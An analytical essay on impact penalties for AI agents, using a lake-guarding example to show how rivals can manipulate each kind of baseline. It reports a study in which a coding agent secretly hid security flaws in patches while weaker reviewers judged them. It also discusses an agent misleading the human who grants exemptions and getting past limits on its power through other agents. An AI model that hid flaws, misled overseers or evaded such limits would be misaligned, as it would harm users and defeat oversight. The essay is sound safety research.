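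Being known to refuse also protects a target less when the extorter has many other targets. Armstrong describes an extorter with twenty targets, where hurting one that refuses may help to frighten the other nineteen, so even a target known to refuse may suffer. Similarly, a rival that threatens twenty towns might drain one town's lake as an example. That town would do no better by being known to refuse, so the test would no longer identify the threat as extortion. Refusal works better when one target faces many possible extorters, because giving in would attract more of them.

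*Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings* (Elhauge, 2016) proposes a related test for contract law. A threat to do something lawful is coercive only if it is contrived, meaning that the threatener would not have done it if threats had been impossible. If the threatener would have done it anyway, announcing it is a useful warning that gives both sides a chance to agree on something better. Elhauge argues that Nozick's mixture of moral and predicted baselines muddles the results and encourages more immoral conduct.

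Under Elhauge's test, a threat can be contrived even if the threatener will carry it out. Debts or commitments that make the threat credible don't excuse it if the threatener took them on only because threats were possible. For example, a rival's threat to drain the lake is still contrived if the rival signed a delivery contract to make draining it worthwhile. Elhauge says the test doesn't require an inquiry into purpose, although having no other reason to act is strong evidence that a threat is contrived.

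### Measuring from what people expected

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, suggested in an online exchange with Krakovna that the baseline could be what people expected the agent to do. He was trying to explain what people experience as impact and had no firm view about whether the idea would work as a penalty.

His example was driving. Under the stepwise inaction baseline, we compare what other drivers do with what would happen if they all passed out at the wheel. There would be crashes and a huge traffic jam, so every driver has a large impact on you just by continuing to drive. If the baseline is instead what you expected, normal driving has almost no impact, and a driver who passes out and causes a crash has a large one.

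Krakovna replied that an inaction baseline could instead compare the driver with one who never left the garage. Shah asked how to choose the starting point for a person, whose life has no obvious equivalent of a training episode. That baseline would also have roads that are always empty, so you would constantly feel the impact of not being able to drive at 120 miles per hour.

An expectation baseline has a similar advantage in the lake example. Suppose again that the guard earns a flat 40 points for a day at its post and λ = 1. Everyone expects the guard to stay and the rival to take 10 units, so the baseline is 90. Standing guard has no impact and scores 40. Leaving scores −30 if the rival has ordered its crew to take 40 units, and −50 if it has ordered 60. A more aggressive order now gives the guard a stronger reason to stay, whereas under the fixed-policies baseline it led the guard to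 leave.

The rival can change the expectation instead. If it spreads a convincing rumour that the guard will be away on Friday, and people know about the order for 60 units, they will expect a lake of 40 units. Standing guard then scores 40 − 50 = −10 and leaving scores 0, so the guard leaves, which makes the rumour true.

The repair agent could manipulate the same baseline. If it announced a week in advance that it would drain the lake, and everyone believed it, the draining would have no measured impact and the repair would score +20. An agent's bad behaviour would also look harmless if people already expected it to behave badly.

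Designers could record people's expectations before the agent starts work and never update the record. Friday's rumour would then not change the baseline, but the record would go out of date, and the rival could start its rumours earlier. Krakovna's more basic objection was that expectations are subjective and hard to collect. A person may even have more than one expectation about the same event. For example, someone surprised by a friend's behaviour may also feel they should have expected it. Shah agreed that there was no clear way to turn the idea into code.

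### What each party may take from the lake

A rights-based baseline is the world in which the agent does nothing and everyone else takes only what they are entitled to. If the rival has no claim to the water, the lake's baseline level stays at 100 no matter how much the rival plans to take, so returning stolen water to the lake does not count as an impact.

This baseline also removes the reason the starting-state baseline gave the guard to slam the valve on the farmer who draws 15 units. If the farmer is entitled to the water, the baseline lake already excludes it, so leaving him alone incurs a penalty of 0. Slamming the valve would incur a penalty of 15 for the water and 10 for the pipe.

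Designers still have to decide whether to leave the rival's wrongful takings out of the baseline only, or also out of the world they compare with it. If they leave them out of both, they calculate the agent's impact as if everyone else respected the rules, whatever the rival does. The table gives the results for λ = 1, with the scores for the agent's choice and its alternative in brackets.

| Situation | Takings left out of the baseline only | Takings left out of both worlds |
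|---|---|---|
| The rival orders 60 units if the guard is away | Guard stays (30 against −60) | Guard stays (40 against 0) |
| Closing the valve bursts a pipe | Guard resists takings above 3.3 units | Guard resists takings above 5 units |
| The rival will empty the lake unless the repair agent does | Agent drains the lake (−80 against −100) | Agent refuses (0 against −80) |
| The rival pays the guard 50 points to announce its absence and leave | Guard refuses (30 against −10) | Guard accepts (50 against 40) |

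Both versions defeat the pumping order for any λ. But if designers leave the takings out of the baseline only, the agent incurs a penalty for every theft it fails to prevent. The repair agent therefore drains the lake itself, as it did under the starting-state baseline. Leaving the takings out of both worlds fixes this, but then the agent incurs no penalty for helping a thief, because telling the rival that the guard is leaving does no harm in a world where the rival respects the town's rights.

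The rival can also stay within its rights by watching the valve and, whenever the guard closes it, crushing forty of its own boulders on its own land. If designers leave takings out of both worlds, this raises the guard's threshold from 5 units to 25, because nobody has a right to stop the rival from making gravel. Threats of lawful action can be coercive, which is the problem Elhauge's article addresses, and a baseline that excludes only unlawful conduct does not exclude them.

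### Who decides the entitlements

The designers have to specify what each party may take, including in a drought or after a farm changes hands. If they leave out the farmer's right to water, the agent will treat his ordinary watering as theft. If they forget the town's right to the lake's fish, a rival can poison the fish without breaking any rule the agent knows about.

The rival can manipulate the baseline again if ownership is disputed. Suppose it finds an old deed that appears to entitle it to 60 units a day, and the agent thinks the deed is valid with probability p. If the deed is valid, standing guard prevents the rival from taking 50 units that belong to it. With takings left out of both worlds, the expected score for standing guard is 40 − 50p at λ = 1, so the agent leaves if p is above 80%. At λ = 2, it leaves if p is above 40%. The rival therefore has a reason to spend money on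 lawyers who can raise p, as well as on pumps.

The town could tell the agent to treat the rival as having no right until a court rules otherwise. That protects the town if its own claim is good, but if the rival's claim is good, the agent can withhold the rival's water for years without any measured impact, and the town has a reason to delay the case.

A rights-based baseline also weakens the limit on what the agent may do. If recovering stolen property does not count as an impact, an agent could take back every stolen object in the district without a penalty for moving them. The thieves might retaliate, but if designers leave other people's wrongful acts out of both of the worlds being compared, the penalty would not cover the retaliation either.

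Zimmerman makes a similar objection to moral accounts of coercion. Nozick held that a worker who has to choose between a bad job and starvation still chooses freely, provided everyone else acted within their rights. Zimmerman answers that people would then have to settle whether capitalism was just before they could ask whether its wages were coercive, and by then the answer would no longer interest anyone. Likewise, designers who had a complete list of entitlements could tell the agent to respect it, and would have little need for an impact penalty.

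It may not be possible to avoid value judgements. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* leaves open whether any account of coercion can be free of them, but points out that some accounts depend on fewer disputed moral claims than others. Designers could likewise include only entitlements that everybody accepts, such as the town's right not to have its lake emptied overnight, and use an ordinary inaction baseline for everything else. The rival would then gain by disputing an entitlement that everybody had previously accepted.

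## Whether any baseline can resist manipulation

Every baseline examined so far fails against at least one kind of manipulation. The following argument, which does not come from any published work, suggests that there may be no baseline that resists every kind.

1. The agent's choice depends on its penalty, and the penalty depends on the baseline.
2. A baseline either changes with rivals' conduct or it doesn't.
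3. If it does, a rival that can make commitments can steer it.
4. If it doesn't, rivals' conduct counts as deviation, so they can raise the agent's penalty or provoke it into interfering.

Therefore no baseline fully separates the agent's choices from its rivals' choices.

The inaction baselines change with the rival's standing order, and an order for 60 units drives the guard away. The starting-state baseline stays at 100 whatever anyone does, but the farmer's 15 units then count as a deviation from it, so the guard bursts a pipe to stop him.

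The conclusion is weaker than it may sound, because even a guard with no penalty responds to rivals. It closes the valve when someone pumps, and it would be useless if it ignored them. The concern is how much extra influence the penalty gives a rival.

### How much difference a baseline can make

An agent compares its options, so a penalty that applies equally to all of them doesn't affect its choice. Suppose the deviation measure is an ordinary distance, as it is when we count units of change, and the agent incurs the penalty once. Write s and s′ for the outcomes of two options. For every baseline b,

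d(s, b) − d(s′, b) ≤ d(s, s′)

because the direct distance from s to b can't be longer than a detour through s′. Compared with the second option, then, the first can lose at most λ times the distance between the two outcomes. If its advantage in reward is larger than that, no baseline can make the agent give it up.

Suppose the guard earns its flat 40 points and the rival has ordered 40 units. The lake ends the day at 90 if the guard stays and at 60 if it leaves, a difference of 30 units, so at λ = 1 no baseline could make the guard leave. The order for 60 units works because it also changes what happens if the guard actually leaves. The outcomes are then 50 units apart, which exceeds the guard's 40 points. To widen the gap, the rival must be able to take the extra water, or at least convince the guard that it can.

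An inaction baseline gives the rival the largest effect the inequality allows, because the baseline is the outcome of one of the options. At λ = 1 and w = 2, the guard's threshold for closing the old valve is 10 units, plus one for each boulder wired to the valve. Some other baselines lower that threshold, but none can raise it.

The inequality also covers unscaled AUP. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), describes AUP as penalising distance in a space where each dimension measures how well the agent could do on one reward function. A one-sided version holds for relative reachability. The inequality doesn't cover penalties that the agent incurs at every step, or AUP's scaling, which a rival can change with a blockade.

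Designers who know the widest gap a rival can create could therefore set λ low enough to prevent the manipulation. A rival that can take at most 60 units can't drive the guard away if λ is below 0.8, and one that could empty the lake can't do so if λ is below about 0.44. But a low λ gives less protection against the agent's own mistakes. If λ were below 0.2, the repair agent would drain the lake for its 20 points even if no rival encouraged it. A λ of 0.3 avoids both problems here, but in other environments there may be no such value. Lindner and colleagues warn that the useful range can be very small, and that designers who lower λ in fixed steps may jump straight from an agent that does nothing to one that is unsafe.

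### When steering does not pay

A rival that can manipulate a baseline may still have no reason to do so. *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (2026) studies a regulator that offers each person incentives based on an estimate of their profile. Someone who imitates a different profile loses something by acting out of character, but becomes more likely to get better offers. The paper defines the advantage of manipulation as how much more utility this person expects from manipulating than from acting honestly.

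At the lake, the town could charge a licence fee for the extra pumps. If the fee were more than the 45 units a day that the rival gains by hiring them, the rival would go back to its old order, but the baseline would still be as easy to manipulate as before.

Designers can also choose what kind of conduct the baseline depends on. The threat-free fallback depends on what the rival wants, and a rights-based baseline depends on what the rival is entitled to. Manipulating these baselines takes a delivery contract or a lawsuit, which may cost more than giving an order to a pump crew.

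This is probably the most useful objection in practice, since a designer only has to ensure that a rival would lose more than it gains by manipulating the baseline. However, it doesn't refute the argument's conclusion, and the protection may fail against a rival that has cheaper pumps or values the water more.

### Subtracting what others do

The argument's last step assumes that rivals' conduct counts as deviation, but a deviation measure could subtract the effects that run through other agents. Triantafyllou and colleagues define such effects by comparing three worlds. In the lake example, the guard is at its post in the first world, and the crew takes 10 units. In the second, the guard is away and the crew takes 40. In the third, the guard is away but the crew acts as if it had seen the guard, so it takes 10. The effect through the crew is the difference in units left in the lake between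 the last two worlds, which is 90 − 60 = 30. That is the guard's whole impact, so subtracting it leaves zero and the guard stays, whatever the rival orders.

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022), Farquhar, Carey and Everitt remove chosen effects from the agent's objective. They call parts of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, "delicate" if they are hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. They train the agent as if the delicate parts would turn out as they would under a default action, so the agent gains nothing by controlling them. Designers could treat the rival's decisions as delicate when they calculate the penalty. They would have to leave the reward unchanged, because otherwise a guard that protects the lake only by deterring people would earn nothing for the water it saves.

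A rival undermines the assumption that makes this safe. Farquhar and colleagues require the delicate part to be stable, meaning that an agent with no motive to influence it is unlikely to harm it by accident. But a rival looks for accidents to exploit. If the guard leaves to recharge, the crew moves in, and a penalty that leaves out the crew's decisions doesn't count the lost water. Nor does it count the loss if the rival pays the guard to leave, which is one side of Turner's trade-off between restraining people and using them. Designers may also be unable to calculate these effects, since experiments can't identify them beyond a single time step, according to Farquhar and colleagues.

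A measure can also leave out objects that nobody cares about. In *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, an action has side effects only if it changes something listed in the insurance contract, such as a database or a security permission, and the agent can't freely and instantly reverse the change. Boulders would not be on the list, so the rival would have to wire the valve to something listed, such as the town's payment system, and risk prosecution.

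Subtraction is therefore an exception to the last step, because rivals' conduct doesn't have to count as deviation. But the penalty no longer covers whatever the designers subtract.

### A prescribed routine

Lindner and colleagues suggest that experts could design a policy known to be safe and use it as the baseline instead of inaction, though they say this takes time and isn't always feasible. Suppose the town writes the guard a routine of standing by the lake and closing the valve whenever anyone pumps. The baseline then includes the closed valve, the burst pipe and the crushed boulders. Closing the valve therefore counts as having no impact, so the guard resists any attempt to take water, whatever the amount.

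The rival can still exploit this baseline. Suppose it wants to flood the road to a competitor's quarry. It wires the valve to a floodgate above the road and pumps out one unit of water. The routine then requires the guard to close the valve, so the baseline includes the flood and the guard receives no penalty for causing it.

### Assuming the worst

A designer could instead base the comparison on the worst that rivals could do, whatever they have actually ordered. Marklund and colleagues reject worst-case value as a yardstick for catastrophe because it represents a capable and malicious agent, while they are concerned with agents that cause harm as a by-product of pursuing some other goal. They use an intermediate reference point, the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want.

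Assuming malice is more reasonable when there are rivals, but a worst-case baseline still fails because a rival can change what happens when the guard leaves. Suppose the baseline is an empty lake and λ = 1. Standing guard scores 40 − 90 = −50. Leaving scores −60 if the rival has ordered 40 units and −40 if it has ordered 60, so the larger order still makes the guard leave.

The repair agent does even worse, because it drains the lake even when no rival is involved. It scores 20 for draining the lake and −100 for leaving it full. Counting only losses wouldn't help, since no outcome is a loss compared with an empty lake.

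Designers could instead measure impact cautiously. Naiff and Goel suggest counting an act as impactful if it is impactful to any human, which means using the highest of people's estimates. They think this is workable because people with opposite values can still agree about how big a change is. But if the rival is one of those people, it can veto an act by claiming that the impact is large, for example by insisting that its boulders are sacred.

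### Hiding or randomising the baseline

If the town kept the baseline secret, the rival could still probe it by trying different orders and watching what the guard does. Secrecy would also make it harder for residents to check why the guard had left.

A baseline that changes at random is harder for other agents to learn. *When In Doubt, Abstain* (2025) studies people who alter their data to get a better decision from an automated classifier. Noise makes this manipulation less effective, but it makes the right answers harder to predict.

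The town faces a similar trade-off at the lake if it picks a baseline at random each morning, using the fixed-policies baseline with probability r and the starting-state baseline otherwise. If the rival has ordered 60 units, the guard leaves only under the fixed-policies baseline. The rival therefore faces the same odds as against a guard that leaves at random, and the extra pumps are worth hiring unless r is below 10%. To deter the rival, the town would have to use the starting-state baseline on more than nine days in ten, and on those days the guard would burst a pipe to stop the farmer.

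A rival that cares only about its average gain is unaffected by not knowing the day's random draw. Randomising can make manipulation unprofitable, but here it does so mainly by replacing one baseline with another that has different faults.

### Recalibrating the penalty weight

Overman and Bayati adjust λ while the agent runs. After each action, λ changes by η(ℓ − α), where ℓ is the loss just observed, on a scale from 0 to 1, α is the average loss that the designers will accept, and η is the step size. The agent becomes more cautious after a loss and less cautious after a quiet spell. If λ starts at λ₀, and the agent always takes its default action once λ reaches λ̄, the average loss up to step t is at most

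α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1) / (t + 1)

The second term shrinks towards zero, so the long-run average is no more than α. The guarantee holds for any sequence of situations, even one that an adversary chooses. It assumes that the default action causes no loss, that the system observes each loss exactly, and that λ̄ is finite.

They tested the method on 300 real software problems. A coding agent wrote three patches for each, and half the time it had secret instructions to hide a security flaw in the most thorough one. Ten weaker reviewers scored the patches. Always choosing the most thorough patch solved 29% of the problems but let through a flawed patch 55% of the time. With a 5% target for flawed patches, the method let one through 5.0% of the time and solved 14.3% of the problems. The default, always choosing the most minimal patch, solved 12%. This is good evidence that the method controls a dishonest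 agent. But the agent was the only adversary in the test, and no outsider could gain from its caution.

At the lake, the default of doing nothing is harmful. Suppose η = 0.1, α = 5%, and the town records a loss of 1 on any day when the lake loses more than 10 units. The rival has a standing order for 60 units, so the guard stays as long as λ is below 0.8, and λ is now 0.75. One night the rival brings a tanker and takes 20 units, which the guard can't prevent. This raises λ by 0.095, to 0.845. The next day the guard leaves, the crew takes 60 units, and λ rises again. The guard never comes back, because each loss raises λ, which keeps the guard away and leads to more losses.

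Designers could make standing guard the default action, so that a higher λ would keep the guard at its post, but they would need to know in advance which action was safe, as with the prescribed routine. Even with a harmless default, the guarantee limits only how much harm occurs. An agent that always takes the default satisfies the guarantee, so it doesn't protect against a rival that wants the agent to be passive.

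The repair agent has the opposite problem. If it has no rival, doing nothing is harmless, so the guarantee applies. Suppose λ starts at 1 and falls by 0.005 on each quiet day. After about 160 days it drops below 0.2, and the agent drains the lake to mend the pipe. λ then rises by 0.095 and takes 19 quiet days to fall back. If the lake refills and there is always another pipe to mend, the agent drains it once every 20 days, which is the 5% rate the designers accepted. Overman and Bayati say the method is less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes and should complement other monitoring.

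A rival might also falsify the reports of losses. Random errors in the reports average out over time, but deliberate errors of up to σ can permanently add as much as σ to the limit on average loss.

*Efficiency, Feasibility, and Incentive-Awareness in Constrained Online Resource Allocation* (Dai, Golrezaei and Jaillet, 2025) provides evidence that people could exploit a self-adjusting weight. The paper studies a planner that repeatedly allocates something scarce, such as computing time, within long-term limits. Standard methods give each limit a price that responds immediately to recent use, so users can exaggerate or hide their needs to shift the prices they face later. In simulations, users that learned from experience misreported their needs under a standard method. Lindner and colleagues note that λ can be understood as the price of a constraint, so it may have the same weakness.

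Dai and colleagues keep the prices frozen for long periods, add random rounds in which users lose by lying, and charge for what users receive. Users then report almost truthfully, and the planner does nearly as well as it could with honest users. Freezing λ would help the guard too. If the town updated it only once every 30 days, one visit from the tanker would add 0.095 and the 29 quiet days would subtract 0.145. λ would end the month at 0.70, with the guard still at its post, and the rival would have to stage three losses in a month to drive the guard away. The charges would be harder to copy, because the town can't bill a thief.

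### Letting a human grant exemptions

Lindner and colleagues suggest that the agent ask its designer for feedback when the penalty is high. At the lake, the guard could ask the town clerk to waive the penalty. The clerk would see that nobody needs the boulders and let the guard close the valve. The clerk could also consider the rival's motives and rights in each case, without needing a complete list of either.

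The rival would then have a reason to deceive the clerk, bribe them or waste their time. Suppose the clerk can review eight requests a day and the rival stages ten takings in one day. If an unanswered request counts as a refusal, the guard doesn't stop two of them. If it counts as approval, a rival that wants the repair agent to drain the lake can keep the clerk busy until the agent's request is approved unread. Even a correct answer may come too late if the rival can finish building its shed overnight.

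The agent also benefits from exemptions, so it may have its own reason to mislead the clerk. Naiff and Goel raise a similar concern about using human ratings to teach a model what counts as impact, because the model might learn to manipulate the check.

A rival can also manipulate a human who grants exemptions. This is harder than manipulating a formula, because the human can become suspicious, ask a colleague or call the police.

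### Comparing the baselines

The table compares the baselines at λ = 1 and w = 2. If closing the valve bursts a pipe worth 10 units of change, the second column gives the largest taking the guard would allow, which the rival could then lock in. The third gives the same figure with forty boulders wired to the valve. The fourth shows whether the guard on a flat 40 points stays when the rival orders 60 units, and whether the repair agent drains the lake when the rival has committed to draining it at dusk if the agent does not.

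| Baseline | Accomplished facts | Coupled countermeasures | Worsened baselines | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 3.3 | 16.7 | Guard stays, repair agent drains | Interferes with the farmer |
| Initial inaction, including the failed signal | 10, or 3.3 if the guard let the crew in | 50 | Guard leaves, repair agent drains | Can lead to harmful offsetting |
| Stepwise inaction with rollouts | 10 | 50, or 90 with the two-pull lever | Guard leaves, repair agent drains | No reason to undo delayed harm |
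| New policies | 10 | 50 | Guard leaves, repair agent drains | Has to predict how everyone would adapt |
| Others' reactions left out | 10 | 10 for a crew, 50 for a machine | Guard stays, repair agent refuses | No penalty for harm through other people |
| Learned from records | 10 | 50 | Guard leaves, repair agent drains | Tests cost the town water |
| Threat-free fallback | 10 | 50 | Guard stays, repair agent refuses | Has to judge rivals' motives |
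| Rights, with takings left out of the baseline only | 3.3 | 16.7 | Guard stays, repair agent drains | Needs a list of entitlements |
| Rights, with takings left out of both worlds | 5 | 25 | Guard stays, repair agent refuses | Needs the list, and ignores help given to thieves |
| What people expected | 3.3 to 10 | 16.7 to 50 | Guard stays, repair agent drains | Rumours change the baseline |
| Prescribed routine | 0 | 0 | Guard stays, repair agent drains | No penalty for harm that the routine causes |
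| Worst case | 10 | 50 | Guard leaves, repair agent drains | Repair agent drains the lake even without a rival |

A randomised baseline falls between the rows it mixes. The two-pull lever raises the stepwise figure to 90 because the penalty counts the boulders twice.

With the expectation baseline, the repair agent drains the lake whether or not people believe the rival. If they do, they expect an empty lake, so draining it is no deviation. If they don't, the agent scores −80 for draining it and −100 for letting the rival drain it. These two scores are the same under the starting-state baseline and the first of the two rights-based baselines. The prescribed routine has the agent leave the sluice alone, but the rival then empties the lake in that baseline, so the agent can drain it without a penalty.

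The range for the expectation baseline depends on whether people foresaw the taking. The row for others' reactions applies if the rival uses a crew at the sluice, because a timer set for the right moment would defeat that baseline.

The guard stays and the repair agent refuses in only three rows. The baselines in those rows disregard other people's decisions, conduct meant to influence the agent, or violations of rights. Someone has to decide what belongs in each category, and the rival can try to disguise its conduct so that it is classified in the rival's favour. Rohin Shah has argued that an impact measure will struggle to be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophe and still let the agent be useful. Capable rivals make that harder, because the baselines that require the fewest judgements are mostly the easiest to exploit.

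### What impact penalties are for

One response is that impact limits suit only settings without capable rivals. A robot that cleans an empty office can safely use a penalty that a rival could exploit. The same penalty is riskier for an agent that guards a lake, negotiates agreements or enforces them, because other people gain when the agent holds back.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, questioned the whole approach because he couldn't see what "low impact" would mean in a world that was changing faster and faster, where he expected people to need AI for jobs such as negotiating with others and enforcing agreements. He thought the idea made more sense if everyone had already agreed not to transform the world with AI and mainly feared doing so by accident. Competition could also push developers to drop the impact penalty, since an agent without it is more useful.

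The other response is that an impact penalty only needs to stop the agent itself from gaining power. Turner considers this aim more important than avoiding ordinary side effects. He thinks a clean solution to it would not need detailed information about what people value, whereas avoiding every side effect eventually would. On this view, the guard's departure isn't a safety failure, because the agent has gained no power. The town loses water, but it can hire a watchman.

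This narrower aim also avoids part of the argument against baselines. A starting-state baseline that covers the whole lake makes the guard interfere with the farmer. If the baseline covers only the agent's own abilities, the agent interferes mainly with attempts to make it more powerful, and designers often want it to resist those. They would have to update the baseline whenever they gave the agent new equipment.

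An inaction baseline is less safe for this purpose, because someone who wants the agent to become powerful can remove almost all of the penalty for gaining power. Suppose an AUP agent can attain 0.4 on its one auxiliary goal, or 0.9 if it has the keys to every valve in the district. Taking the keys would normally count as a deviation of 0.5. But if a rival has arranged to deliver them later that day, the agent will have them even if it does nothing, so taking them now brings almost no penalty.

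The agent's power may also grow through the actions of others. Naiff and Goel describe how an agent can get around a limit on its own abilities by building a second agent that it doesn't control, or by persuading a human to do what it wants. A rival with similar goals might help without being asked.

A commenter objected to Turner's focus on a single agent. The commenter argued that power-seeking becomes catastrophic mainly when power-seekers with different goals interact, so a theory of it has to include more than one agent. Turner replied that the simplest workable design shouldn't need to track other agents' power, as long as the AI didn't gain much power for itself.

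The lake example favours Turner's narrower aim over using impact penalties to control everything a guard does. A limit on the guard's own abilities can still work when a rival has tricked it into leaving. But if the lake is the town's only water supply, a guard that stands aside can also contribute to a disaster, so the town would need protection that doesn't depend on the penalty.
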